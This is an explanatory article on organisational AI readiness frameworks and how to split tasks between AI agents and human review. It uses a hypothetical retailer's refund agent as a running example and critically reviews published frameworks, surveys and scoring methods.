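# Organisational AI readiness frameworks and the division of tasks between automation and human supervision

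## What organisations decide before they hand work to AI

Organisational AI readiness is how far an organisation has the resources, skills, processes and commitment to use artificial intelligence (AI) and get value from it. Academic researchers and technology companies have published many frameworks for assessing it. *AI Readiness in Organisations* (Kretschmer, Coen and Orth, 2026), a literature review from a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, similarly defines it as the preparedness and capacity to use AI "in a value-creating way", and finds no consensus on which factors make it up.

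An organisation that judges itself ready must still decide which work the AI may do alone, which work a person must check and which work stays with people. The line between these is the task boundary. Readiness describes the whole organisation, but the boundary can fall in a different place for every task, so neither determines the other.

### A retailer and its refunds

In one hypothetical case, an online retailer of household goods wants AI to handle refund requests. At present, a clerk finds the order, checks the returns policy and either sends the money back or explains the refusal. The retailer is considering an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software tools. The agent would read the customer's message, look up the order, apply the policy, instruct the payment system and write the reply.

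The retailer's readiness depends on its records, policies and staff. If the warehouse logs returned parcels late, the agent will refuse refunds to people who have already sent their goods back. The written policy may omit exceptions that experienced clerks make. Someone has to answer for the agent's mistakes and have the authority to switch it off. The clerks also have to be willing to work with it, which they may not be if they expect it to replace them.

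To set the task boundary, an organisation has to divide the work into tasks, each small enough that someone can judge its result on its own. Handling refunds involves several tasks. One is finding the order, which the retailer might let the agent do alone. For an unopened item returned on time, the retailer might use monitoring, in which the agent pays the refund while a member of staff watches the payments and can step in or reverse them. A claim that a vase arrived broken needs more judgement, so the retailer might use review before action, in which the agent proposes a decision that takes effect only once a clerk approves it.

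Escalation means passing a case from the AI to a person when the case meets a stated condition, such as a customer mentioning an injury. It fails if the AI doesn't recognise the condition. The retailer may also keep some work entirely with people, such as deciding whether to accuse a regular customer of fraud.

The two decisions constrain each other. Reviewing AI work before it is acted on requires oversight capacity, meaning qualified people with the time, information and authority to check the work and overrule it. A retailer that plans to shrink its customer-service team and have the remaining clerks approve every damage claim may not be ready for the division of work it has chosen. Another retailer with very poor records could still safely let AI draft replies for clerks to correct.

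### Adoption, maturity and current use

Readiness is often confused with adoption and maturity. A business has adopted AI once it uses AI for something, whether or not it is ready. Maturity is how advanced an organisation's general use of AI is, and a maturity model ranks it on a scale of stages. A retailer whose marketing department has used AI for years could rank high on such a scale and still have returns records that no agent should rely on.

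Adoption is the easiest of the three to count. The *Fortune* article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that 25.0% of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. Current use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. The figures come from a Census Bureau survey, as reported by Goldman Sachs.

In the survey reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI "in producing goods or services". It now covers any business function, so earlier results are not comparable with later ones. In the spring of 2026, around 14% of retail businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% of businesses nationally, and about 17% of retailers expected to use it within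 six months.

A firm's report that it uses AI is weak evidence of how it divides tasks between AI and people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, draws on extra questions the Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it solely to augment tasks, which means people still did part of the work. About 18% of all firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, in some cases without the firm formally adopting it. In those cases, employees may have decided which tasks to give to AI before management knew the decision had to be made.

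### Why an agent changes the question

When an AI system only produces a forecast or a draft, somebody has to read the output before anything happens, so the organisation gets a checkpoint without having to design one. An agent can act before anyone reads its output. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic AI as planning and carrying out multi-step actions with little or no human input.

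Suppose a customer who has ordered the same lamp twice writes to say that one arrived broken, and the AI agent picks the wrong order. Every later step is correct for the order it picked. The policy allows a refund, the payment goes through, the order closes and the customer gets a polite reply. A clerk might not see any of this until the customer complains again. By then the error is in the records, where the next clerk or agent will take it for fact. If the AI had only drafted the reply, a clerk could have noticed the wrong order number before the refund was paid.

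The problem grows when several agents share the work. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that groups of agents face familiar organisational problems, such as detecting errors before they cascade and allocating permissions to use tools. They also fail in ways that comparison with a human team can hide. They lose context when one agent hands work to another, and they treat compressed summaries as authoritative. Liu calls the cost of keeping information usable across these handoffs, including the cost of verification, "contextual transaction cost". The last handoff, to a human reviewer, matters as much as the others. A clerk who receives a recommendation to approve a damage claim, but not the customer's photograph, has no basis for deciding whether to approve it.

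Liu supports the argument with a simulation of 8,000 artificial knowledge-work tasks and recorded runs of real language-model agents on work such as software repair and legal review. Liu offers these as evidence about mechanisms, not as estimates of how often deployed agents fail. Liu proposes that organisations deliberately design the connection between agents and people, an "interface organization". The design specifies which outputs may enter human work, what evidence must accompany them, what the agents may do and where human judgement stays mandatory.

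The retailer therefore needs to decide which actions the AI may take, as well as which outputs it may produce. Permission to read an order is different from permission to pay money out. Monitoring protects the retailer only if staff can notice a bad payment in time to stop it or can get the money back afterwards.

### Three older ideas

Donta and colleagues argue that technical design alone cannot explain what agents do in real settings, because the organisation around them shapes the result. The argument is much older than AI. The socio-technical approach, which began in British coal mines, treats a technology and the people, roles and routines around it as one system to be designed together.

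In 1951 Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of the "longwall" method of mining, introduced with mechanisation. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that the method split the work into one-man-one-task roles and left coordination to supervisors, whose control became coercive. The two men had seen an alternative at a Yorkshire seam, where groups of miners swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Output there was high and accidents were few. The regional coal board feared losing managerial control and balked at their mentioning the seam in the 1951 paper.

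Stronger evidence came later from Durham, where self-organising groups of 40 to 50 men worked a longwall face. Trist reported that their output was 25 percent higher than on a face with similar conditions, equipment and personnel, and that accidents, sickness and absenteeism fell by half. The comparison is small and Trist was hardly neutral, but both faces used the same equipment, as the argument requires.

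Trist's colleague Fred Emery later recast the principle as joint optimisation. The original aim was to find the best match between the technical and social systems. Emery argued that an organisation has to optimise the two together, because optimising either one alone makes the whole perform worse. An organisation would make this mistake if it used an AI agent to settle easy refund cases quickly but left clerks with only angry customers and no case history. Workers were already supervising automation around 1960, when Tavistock studies of chemical plants and power stations found them standing outside the technology, adjusting, interpreting and monitoring it.

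*A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009), a paper on organisational change that deals mainly with health care, defines readiness as a shared psychological state with two parts. Change commitment is the members' shared resolve to carry out a change, and it depends largely on how much they value that change. Change efficacy is their shared belief that together they can do it, which depends on whether they think they know what the change demands, have the resources for it and can manage it in their present circumstances.

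This theory treats readiness as something an organisation's members share. If the retailer's managers are confident about the refund agent and its clerks are not, an average of the two groups describes neither. Weiner says that shared readiness does not exist when members disagree in this way, and advises analysts to study smaller units.

Weiner also held that readiness is specific to a particular change. A health-care organisation with a good working climate and a record of successful projects might be very ready for electronic medical records but quite unready for a new scheduling system. The same reasoning supports assessing system-specific readiness for AI instead of giving a whole company a single score. System-specific readiness is how prepared an organisation is to deploy a particular AI system at a particular scale.

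High readiness does not guarantee good results. People can diligently implement a badly designed system, and they can overestimate their own abilities. Weiner's paper proposes the theory but does not test it. It cites reviews that found limited evidence of reliability or validity for most of the available questionnaires.

Weiner's theory concerns what people in an organisation think and feel, while the technology-organisation-environment (TOE) framework concerns their circumstances, sorting the causes of technology adoption into three groups. The technological context covers relevant equipment and processes inside and outside the firm. The organisational context includes the firm's size, management structure, staff and spare resources. The environmental context includes competitors, the wider economy and regulation.

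The framework comes from Tornatzky, Fleischer and Chakrabarti's *The processes of technological innovation* (1990). Rocco DePietro, Edith Wiarda and Mitchell Fleischer wrote the chapter in which it appears, according to *Technology-organization-environment framework*, an entry in the online theory catalogue TheorizeIt. Researchers often credit the framework to Tornatzky and Fleischer instead.

The TOE framework explains adoption. It may help explain why one retailer buys a refund agent and its competitor does not, but it does not cover whether the purchase pays off or which refunds a clerk should approve. Kretschmer and colleagues list eleven publications on AI readiness that draw on the framework, so this limit affects a good deal of later work.

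### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have used very different methods to study readiness and the division of tasks between AI and people. Interviews and literature reviews show which conditions managers and scholars consider important. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems, because the designers of readiness frameworks may have borrowed factors from one another. Surveys can test whether organisations with higher readiness scores report better results. But if the same manager rates both readiness and results in one sitting, optimism alone can produce a correlation.

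Theory about how to divide tasks between AI and people can show when a check is worthwhile, but the answer depends on the values assumed. Ratings by workers and AI experts show which tasks people want to hand over and which they think AI can do. These opinions are useful, but they do not measure how well AI performs. To find out how reliably people catch a machine's mistakes, researchers run experiments in which they can plant errors and count how many the participants find, though the participants seldom have real customers waiting.

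Standards and laws set out what organisations should or must do, but they do not show whether organisations comply or whether compliance helps. Records of deployed agents come closest to the retailer's own situation, but they are affected by selection because companies choose which tasks to automate and which results to publish. There is also rarely a matching company that divided the work between AI and people differently.

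## What readiness frameworks measure: evidence from interviews and literature reviews

Researchers build AI readiness frameworks from interviews with managers or from existing publications. They give each statement about what helps or hinders AI adoption a short label, called a code. They then merge codes that mean roughly the same thing into factors, and group the factors under broad headings called readiness dimensions. Some also write indicators, statements an organisation can agree or disagree with to rate itself on each factor.

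Suppose a clerk at the online retailer that wants AI to handle its refunds complains to an interviewing researcher that the warehouse logs returned parcels late. The researcher might code this as "late records", merge it with complaints about wrong addresses into a factor called data quality, and put that factor under a dimension called data. Another researcher might file the same complaint under staffing, because the warehouse has too few people to log parcels on time. The list of factors therefore depends on the researchers' judgement as well as the organisations they study.

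### Interviews with 25 experts

Jöhnk, Weißert and Wyrtki (2020), in *Ready or Not, AI Comes*, interviewed 25 experts from their own professional network. They held 24 interviews, one of them with two experts, averaging just under an hour each. Most interviewees were senior, including chief executives, heads of IT and a member of an insurer's executive board. Half of the interviews were with people whose organisations had not yet reached continued use of AI, so much of what these people said about readiness was expectation. The researchers stopped when further interviews raised no significant new topics.

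One of the three authors coded the first twelve interviews and produced 492 codes in six broad categories. The other twelve interviews brought the total to 895. The whole team then sorted the codes into 35 factors over five workshops of about an hour each, using the TOE framework as a guide. Because they wanted factors that managers could act on, they dropped technological and environmental factors or rewrote them as organisational responses. This left 23 factors, none of which is specifically about competition or regulation.

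In an online appendix, Jöhnk and colleagues describe testing the wording of their 76 draft indicators by shuffling them and asking seven AI researchers to match each one to a factor. The researchers picked the intended factor 72.74% of the time. They did worse on the data factors (62.43%) than on the others (78.43%), which suggests that even specialists could not always tell data availability from data accessibility. Jöhnk and colleagues then reworded, regrouped and dropped items, ending with 18 factors and 58 indicators. They do not report repeating the exercise with the final wording. Correct matching shows only that the indicators are clear, so an organisation could agree with all 58 and still fail with AI.

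The 18 factors fall into five categories. The first, strategic alignment, covers whether AI suits the organisation's business, whether top management supports it, and whether it fits existing processes. It also covers the organisation's habit of basing decisions on data and the readiness of its customers. One indicator of customer readiness is tolerance of errors in products or services that use AI. The retailer could hardly claim this, since people waiting for refunds do not forgive mistakes easily.

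The resources category covers budget, personnel and IT infrastructure. One personnel indicator is whether the organisation has business analysts who understand both its field and AI. One interviewee called such people "interpreters of the technology", who can translate between business needs and technical ones.

The knowledge category covers employees' awareness of AI, their training and AI ethics. The ethics indicators are weak, because a company could agree with two of the three without changing anything it does. Those two require only that the organisation "acknowledges" that algorithmic decisions are hard to explain and that AI calls for new measures against discrimination and safety violations. The third concerns measures to ensure ethical conduct.

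Culture covers innovativeness, collaboration between departments and change management. A typical indicator is that employees are willing to innovate radically. Ten of the 58 indicators, spread over four of the five dimensions, are about whether someone is willing to do something, which is close to what Weiner calls change commitment. But a manager usually fills in the form and may not know what the clerks are willing to do.

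Data has 19 of the 58 indicators, more than any other dimension, but only four factors: availability, quality, accessibility and flow. One indicator of quality is that data "represents real-world events". The retailer does not meet this indicator if its records show a parcel as missing when it is already on a shelf in the warehouse.

The emphasis on data partly reflects the fact that the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed. The interviewees mostly had in mind organisations that train models on their own data, and one warned that people underestimate how much training data they need. A retailer that buys an agent built on an existing language model may have nothing to train. It still needs correct order records, but it has less use for an indicator about turning unstructured data into structured data.

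The paper does not weight the factors. It argues that the right priorities depend on what the organisation wants AI for, and on its industry, customers and products. A sample assessment in the appendix gives each factor a percentage and compares it with an industry benchmark and a target level, but the figures are only illustrative.

The interviews suggest that readiness helps organisations adopt AI and that adopting AI makes them more ready. Several interviewees described starting with a small project, showing colleagues that it worked and building skills from there. If they are right, an organisation cannot become fully ready before it adopts any AI, and a correlation between readiness and successful adoption could mean that either one led to the other.

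### Forty studies under three headings

A literature review can cover far more organisations than one team could interview. For *A Systematic Literature Review on Organizational Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Hirtranusi, Ranti and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in October 2025. They retrieved 190 records, read 52 papers in full and kept 40. Of these 40, 45% were surveys or other quantitative studies, 30% were qualitative, and the rest were mixed or conceptual. Most of the 40 came from Europe, Asia or North America.

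They extracted 124 statements about readiness from the 40 papers and condensed them into 35 factors, then into 12 themes, four for each dimension of the TOE framework:

- Technology: system capability, data and analytics readiness, technology usability, and innovation capability.
- Organisation: knowledge and learning, cultural and governance alignment, human and structural readiness, and strategic and managerial support.
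- Environment: regulatory and policy context, market dynamics, collaborative ecosystem, and social legitimacy and ethics.

"Human and structural readiness" means skills, training and money. "Collaborative ecosystem" refers to vendors and partners, which matter a good deal to a retailer that cannot build its own agent. "Social legitimacy" is whether the public accepts the use of AI.

According to the review, the dimensions also depend on one another. Good infrastructure achieves little without leadership and skilled staff, leadership achieves little without good data, and regulation and public trust affect how much an organisation gains from either. This is plausible, but most of the evidence cannot establish it because, by the review's own account, nearly half of the studies are quantitative and collect data at a single point in time, and few follow organisations over time.

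The authors fixed the three TOE headings in advance, so the neat arrangement of the themes is not a discovery. Of their 124 statements, exactly 40 fall under each heading, and the authors set the other four aside. It is very unlikely that 40 papers on different industries would contain equal numbers of technological, organisational and environmental conditions, and the authors do not explain the even split.

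Their finding that the TOE framework dominates research on AI readiness has a similar problem. They searched for papers on AI adoption that mentioned either TOE or all three of the words technology, organisation and environment, and they excluded papers without a basis in TOE or a related theory. They report that about 95% of the papers used TOE, but these criteria would select mostly TOE papers even if most researchers ignored the framework.

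Some of the reporting is careless too. The authors first say that 190 records remained after they had filtered out conference papers and book chapters, but later report that most of the 138 records they then excluded were documents of that kind or not in English. The reference list gives two different papers the same digital identifier, so at least one entry must be wrong. The authors say they used ChatGPT to support the synthesis and organise the references, and that they checked the results. Readers should look up the studies behind a theme before using it.

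### A fourth dimension for learning

Kretschmer and colleagues searched more widely. They ran 24 searches in Scopus, found 485 publications after removing duplicates, and selected 42 to read in full. They added seven more from an online search and from the references of papers already found, partly because academic databases miss self-assessment tools from technology companies such as Microsoft. They scored each source from 1 to 4 for relevance and kept the 34 that scored 3 or 4. Half of these are conceptual frameworks and half are working assessment tools.

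The 34 sources yielded 372 factors, of which 301 remained after repeated terms were removed. The TOP-L framework groups these into four dimensions: technology (80 factors), organisation (110), people (85) and learning (26). Each dimension has five clusters of related factors.

The paper adds learning to older socio-technical models, which it argues describe what an organisation needs but not how it comes to have it. The learning dimension covers culture and knowledge sharing, building skills through experience, and adjusting the use of AI in response to monitoring and feedback. The paper also distinguishes learning that improves performance within existing assumptions from learning that questions those assumptions. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, the retailer might correct its written policy. After several such refusals, it might instead ask whether the agent should decide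 that kind of case. An organisation that never questions its assumptions will probably keep its original division of tasks between AI and people, even when the evidence is against it.

That makes learning a sensible addition, but the factors themselves did not require it. To group the factors by meaning, the study used a purpose-built application on PartyRock, an Amazon service for making small AI tools. Without preset headings, the application tended to produce more groups than the study considered practical. When given the four dimensions, it placed every factor under one of them, which the study took as evidence that the dimensions fit the data well.

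The test was too easy to pass because, as the authors describe it, the application assigns every term to a preset heading whenever it is given such headings. It would also have placed every factor under four quite different headings. The authors repeatedly reviewed the groupings against theory and the literature, which may have caught some odd placements. Other researchers cannot repeat that check because the conference paper was too short to list the individual factors.

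TOP-L is meant to be the basis for a readiness check, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. The check would profile a firm's strengths and weaknesses instead of placing the firm at a stage, as a maturity model does. It has not yet been validated.

### Where the frameworks agree and differ

| Subject | Jöhnk and colleagues | Hirtranusi and colleagues | Kretschmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
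| Data | A dimension with four factors | One theme under technology | One cluster under technology |
| Infrastructure | A factor under resources | System capability, under technology | Clusters for IT architecture and for integration |
| Skills | Personnel and training, in two dimensions | Human and structural readiness | A cluster under people |
| Leadership | Top management support | Strategic and managerial support | A cluster of 12 factors under people |
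| Strategy | A dimension with five factors | Same theme as leadership | A cluster under organisation |
| Environment | Only as the organisation's response, such as preparing customers | A dimension with four themes | A cluster under organisation, and a context to consider before the assessment |
| Learning | Staff training only | One theme under organisation | A dimension with 26 factors |
| Ethics | A factor under knowledge | Part of two themes, one internal and one about public trust | Part of a governance cluster, and of a learning cluster |
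| Human oversight | No factor | No theme | Possibly within the cluster on roles and human-AI interaction |

All three frameworks include data, infrastructure, skills, leadership and strategy. Maturity models cover much the same topics. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026), five dimensions recur across these models, including strategy, data, technology and infrastructure, and governance and ethics. A manager could use any of the three frameworks as a first checklist and miss few of the basic items in the other two.

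The frameworks differ partly because they serve different purposes. Jöhnk and colleagues left out most external conditions because managers cannot change them. Hirtranusi and colleagues kept them because they were explaining adoption, and a new law or an aggressive competitor can push a firm into adopting AI whether or not it is prepared. For example, a retailer in a strictly regulated market would look less ready on a framework that counts regulation as a condition than on one that counts only the retailer's own efforts.

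How a framework classifies ethics also affects how an organisation might address a weakness in it. If ethics is treated as a kind of knowledge, the natural remedy is training, but if it is treated as part of governance, the organisation may need rules and someone with the authority to enforce them.

### Which tasks to automate

The human oversight row has the fewest entries in the table. This supports a common complaint that readiness frameworks help an organisation decide whether it can adopt AI, but not which tasks to give to AI. Two parts of the frameworks come closest to helping with the second decision.

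Jöhnk and colleagues call one readiness factor AI-process fit. Its indicators are that the organisation documents and standardises its processes, and that it is willing to redesign them or create new ones to accommodate AI. One interviewee, who ran an IT automation centre at a manufacturer, described a process with many individual steps at which a person decides whether to "go left, go right", and called such a lack of standardisation "a very strong hurdle" for AI.

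This factor offers some guidance on dividing tasks, because a standardised step is easier to hand over than an improvised one. The retailer could conclude that refunds for unopened items suit the agent better than claims about broken vases. But the factor treats a person's decision mainly as an obstacle and leaves out the consequences of a mistake, which are often the reason for keeping a person there. Even a fully standardised process can need review before action, because a wrong payment is hard to recover.

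None of the 18 factors covers who checks the AI's work or who may overrule it, which is surprising because one part of each interview dealt with how people and AI interact and what that means for companies. The interviewee from the insurer's executive board did limit where AI was used, deciding to start with internal processes and keep it away from customers and brokers while the company was still learning. Jöhnk and colleagues cite this decision as an example of how the purpose of adoption can shift over time, but they do not make it a factor.

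The other candidate is a cluster in TOP-L's people dimension, which combines AI-specific roles, human-AI interaction, teamwork between people and AI, and decision-making. An organisation that assessed itself on these subjects would at least have to discuss who does what. But without seeing the individual factors, nobody outside the team can tell whether any of them concerns approval, monitoring or escalation. Kretschmer and colleagues also write that organisations have to learn to interpret and validate AI output critically. That covers the reviewer's skill, but oversight capacity also depends on other things, such as having enough time to review each case.

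McClure and Gerdau (2026) warn in *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* that AI can increase workloads when it produces output faster than people can review it. They list this among technical causes of failure, although adding reviewers or giving the AI fewer tasks is as likely to solve the problem as better technology.

Some researchers treat the choice of tasks for AI separately from organisational readiness. Naheed's thesis on AI adoption reviews readiness frameworks under one theme and "AI suitability frameworks", which include task complexity, under another. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) describe a continuum from low to high human intervention, and say that organisations need to determine where each AI tool belongs on it and redesign the whole workflow to match. A readiness assessment could prompt an organisation to make these decisions,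 but does not make them itself.

The complaint is largely right, although the frameworks do cover whether a process is orderly enough for AI and, in TOP-L, whether people have roles around it. They contain no rule for dividing tasks, and a single rating for a whole organisation could not supply one, because AI "is not a single adoption object" (*Ready for What?*, 2026). Such a rating also does not establish whether the organisation is ready for a specific system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) points out that a hospital can be ready for AI in general and still lack the operator training that a particular model requires.

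### What software practitioners would pay for

A framework for software organisations in the early stages of adopting AI goes further on oversight. Tavantzis, Lambiase and colleagues (2027) present it in *From challenge to change*, a paper from Aalborg University and Chalmers University of Technology that appeared online in August 2026. They began by comparing 43 models of organisational change, the oldest from 1947, with the difficulties that two of the researchers had identified in earlier interviews with ten professionals at four organisations.

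The older models covered nearly all of the difficulties, such as resistance to change and poor communication. The researchers found three exceptions: using outside AI services carefully with company data, getting different generations to work together, and losing skills by relying on AI. They went back to the ten interviews to fill these gaps. Governance and ethics, one of the nine dimensions in their framework, came entirely from the interviews. This suggests that a company relying on standard change-management advice would overlook the checking of AI output.

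The interviews provide little evidence on this point, though. Nine of the ten interviewees supported training employees, and seven wanted clear guidelines for using AI. Only two mentioned evaluating the quality of its output, and only one mentioned monitoring work for over-reliance on it.

The framework includes appointing people to audit AI-assisted work, which the researchers mark as their own suggestion. They place current efforts at a level of automation where AI proposes actions and people can veto them. The framework also includes a measure that compares how much the AI produces with how much people review or approve. The retailer could use this measure to find out what share of refunds its clerks check, but not whether they check the right ones. A clerk who reviews every unopened return and no damage claims could still produce a reassuring ratio.

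To find out what practitioners consider important, the researchers surveyed people who work in software, recruiting them through personal contacts and an online platform. They discarded 35 of 140 responses as incomplete or suspect, which left 105. Almost half of these respondents were software developers. Each one divided an imaginary $100 among the nine dimensions, so an even split would have given each dimension about $11.10. On average they gave:

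| Dimension | Average allocation |
|---|---|
| Up-skilling | $15.20 |
| AI strategy design | $15.10 |
| Governance and ethics | $11.60 |
| AI strategy evaluation | $11.40 |
| Leadership | $11.00 |
| Communication | $10.60 |
| Collaboration | $9.60 |
| Organisational culture | $8.40 |
| Organisational dynamics | $7.10 |

Tavantzis and colleagues conclude that practitioners prioritise procedural matters such as strategy over human-centred safeguards, which they describe as comparatively underfunded. The ranking partly supports this. They count two dimensions as the framework's guardrails: governance and ethics, and organisational dynamics, which covers internal politics and resistance. These received $18.70 in total, compared with $26.50 for the two strategy dimensions.

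But governance and ethics came third of nine and received slightly more than an even share, so "underfunded" is too strong. Up-skilling, which is about people as much as procedure, came first. The researchers caution that the allocations reflect current problems and may not show what makes adoption succeed in the long run. They also suggest that companies may be deliberately building skills first and leaving governance for later. That order would be risky for a company that plans to let an agent act on its own, because the agent can make mistakes from its first day.

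Respondents also named difficulties their organisations faced, most often caution about sensitive data (49 mentions). 31 respondents mentioned identifying where AI is effective and where it is not, which is close to the question of task boundaries. Fewer mentioned differing views on AI within the organisation (21 mentions).

The researchers then discussed the framework in two workshops with four experts, three of them from the same automotive company. Three of the four rated its steps. Keeping people involved in judging AI output was among the governance steps most often rated feasible, but no governance step had unanimous support. Some participants worried that fear of AI could lead to excessive controls. With so few raters, the results are useful mainly as a list of objections to expect.

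### Shared sources and missing tests

The maturity paper on small and medium-sized firms says the overlap among models suggests a "shared understanding" of AI, but the frameworks also borrow from one another. In their appendix, Jöhnk and colleagues cite a 2019 conference paper by Pumplun and colleagues for ten of their 18 factors. Kretschmer and colleagues then drew on both works for TOP-L. If both works name top management support, removing the duplicate doesn't make them independent evidence for that factor.

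The TOE review by Hirtranusi and colleagues also draws on these interviews, citing the study by Jöhnk and colleagues to support its claim that technology needs leadership and skilled people to be useful. A reader who found this claim in all three frameworks might count three sources of evidence for it, even though part of the support would come from the same 25 people.

Some of the borrowing is from companies that sell AI products. Jöhnk and colleagues cite a document by Intel among their references for IT infrastructure. One indicator for that factor is that the organisation can supply enough processing power for AI. The indicator may be sensible, but Intel makes processors and has an interest in customers deciding they need more. Kretschmer and colleagues deliberately included companies' assessment tools because many firms use them, and such tools reflect their makers' priorities.

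Each summary of earlier work also loses detail. The consultants McClure and Gerdau synthesise 20 sources, including industry surveys and earlier reviews. They report that AI policy ranked last among 23 readiness factors across 52 studies, but do not explain what the ranking measured. Researchers may have judged policy unimportant, or just mentioned it less often than data and skills. A manager deciding whether to write an AI policy needs to know which of these the ranking reflects.

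The choice of interviewees also limits the frameworks. Jöhnk and colleagues chose people they knew and considered well informed, and they note that the results mainly reflect the views of experts in management. Interviewing these experts is a reasonable way to learn what managers worry about, but a poor way to learn whether a clerk has time to read the cases that the AI passes on. This may be one reason why oversight is missing from the factors Jöhnk and colleagues list.

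None of the four research teams compared organisations' readiness with what happened after they adopted AI. Jöhnk and colleagues leave for future research the question of how the factors, alone and in combination, affect the success of adoption. They also warn that companies tend to be biased when they assess themselves. Hirtranusi and colleagues found few studies linking readiness to performance over time, and even fewer connecting it to established methods for measuring the business value of technology.

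## Whether readiness scores predict results: evidence from surveys

To test whether readiness predicts success with AI, researchers turn a framework into a score and check whether organisations with higher scores do better. The scoring method matters as much as the questions, because two reasonable methods can rank the same organisations in opposite orders.

### From questionnaire to score

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, has one of the better documented tools. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) sets out 20 dimensions under six headings. MITRE also intends the model for assessing readiness. Each dimension has one multiple-choice question, and each answer corresponds to one of five levels, from "initial" to "optimized".

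An organisation first decides whether to assess a single project, the whole company or something in between. A team collects evidence such as policies and audit results, records it next to each answer and debates the level, and the team leader makes the final decision. If several business units are relevant to a dimension, the team uses the lowest level among them, since all of them have reached at least that level. The organisation then sets a target for each dimension and repeats the assessment every six to twelve months.

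One dimension is how an organisation monitors its AI systems after deployment. At level 1 it has no systematic way of dealing with problems. At level 3 it has a defined process for detecting problems such as inaccurate output and leaks of private data, and at level 5 it uses data about past failures to improve its monitoring. An online retailer that learned of its refund agent's mistakes only when customers complained would be at level 1.

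The tool also touches on how to divide tasks between AI and people. A policy listing decisions that the organisation should never delegate to AI counts as evidence for two of the dimensions, but an assessor can confirm that the policy exists without judging whether it lists the right decisions.

The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 for monitoring are word for word the same as those for the reliability of AI systems, so an organisation with excellent monitoring could earn credit twice in any total score.

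Other tools give some answers more weight than others. In *A Preliminary multidimensional AI readiness assessment model for SME's*, Naheed, Pinto and Pirola (2025) propose that experts first rate how serious each item is for small and medium-sized firms. A firm's weighted ratings then place it in one of four states for each factor: informal, struggling, approaching or desirable. They do not give a formula for combining the weights and ratings, and they have not yet tried the model in firms.

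### Averages, minimums and profiles

Suppose the retailer and a competitor rate themselves from 1 to 5 on the same five dimensions:

| Dimension | Retailer | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 5 | 4 |
| Leadership | 5 | 4 |
| Skills | 4 | 4 |
| Oversight capacity | 1 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **4.0** |
| **Minimum** | **1** | **4** |

The averages are the same, yet the retailer has almost nobody able to check the agent's work and overrule it. Good data and keen managers do not make up for this if the plan is for clerks to approve every damage claim. Giving oversight capacity more weight helps less than one might expect. If it counted double, the retailer's average would still be 3.5. The average would fall below 3 only if oversight capacity counted more than three and a half times as much as each other dimension.

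A single total has the same weakness. Earley's *AI Readiness Maturity Model* (2020), a consultancy's tool last updated in September 2026, adds scores on 17 factors into a total out of 370. A client that scored 280 could not tell from the total whether it was fairly good at everything or very bad at one thing.

Taking the minimum avoids this but discards a lot of information. The retailer would score 1, the same as if it had rated itself 1 on everything, and years of work on its data would not raise its score. A minimum is also sensitive to error, because one careless answer can determine the score. The more dimensions a tool has, the more likely at least one answer will be too low.

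Some tools apply a minimum more narrowly. Defra's *Scoring & Implementation*, guidance from the UK's environment department, rates each of 17 dimensions separately, so a gap in one does not lower the rating for another. An organisation reaches a level in a dimension only if it meets every criterion at that level and at all the levels below.

A profile reports each rating separately, without a total. It would show the retailer's problem at once, but it cannot rank organisations, and managers still have to decide which weaknesses matter. Their decision should depend on the planned use. The retailer could require at least a 4 for oversight capacity before it lets the agent pay refunds, and accept less if the AI only sorts incoming messages. MITRE's separate targets allow for this. MITRE says on its website that not every organisation will need or want level 5 under every heading.

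A readiness score that averages several dimensions lets strength in one make up for weakness in another, whereas a score set by the weakest dimension does not. Researchers can use necessary condition analysis to test whether strengths do compensate for weaknesses, by checking whether an outcome ever occurs without a certain level of some factor. Casado-Molina used it in a survey of 252 chief executives with no experience of AI, but the outcome was their intention to buy AI, so the survey cannot show which weaknesses make a deployment fail.

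### What surveys of firms have found

Most survey research on readiness uses structural equation modelling. Researchers cannot observe readiness directly, so they ask several questions about it and combine the answers into one variable, called a construct. They do the same for the outcome and for any steps in between. Then they draw arrows from presumed causes to presumed effects and estimate the strength of each arrow simultaneously.

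The strength of each arrow is its path coefficient. A standardised coefficient of 0.3 from readiness to performance means that the model predicts a firm one standard deviation above another in readiness will be 0.3 standard deviations higher in performance, if the two are equal on the model's other variables. The researchers choose which way the arrows point. A model with an arrow reversed may fit the data just as well, so the method alone cannot establish that readiness came first.

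Atobishi and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration*, surveyed 245 senior executives in Saudi Arabia. They defined organisational readiness narrowly, as having the money and technical skills to deploy AI. In their model, readiness helps a firm notice market opportunities. This leads the firm to experiment with AI on new products and ways of doing business, which improves its innovation performance.

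Readiness had a medium-sized effect on noticing opportunities (f² = 0.182, where the usual threshold for a medium effect is 0.15). Its direct path to experimenting with AI was weak (0.151), but the path from experimenting to innovation performance was much stronger (0.604). Multiplying these two coefficients gives an indirect effect of readiness on performance of about 0.09 in the model. The path through noticing opportunities adds to this.

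The 0.604 is probably too high. The same executives reported on both experimenting and performance, and the two constructs overlap, since experimenting partly covers inventing new products with AI and performance partly covers producing new products. An executive who is proud of a recent launch would tend to rate both highly.

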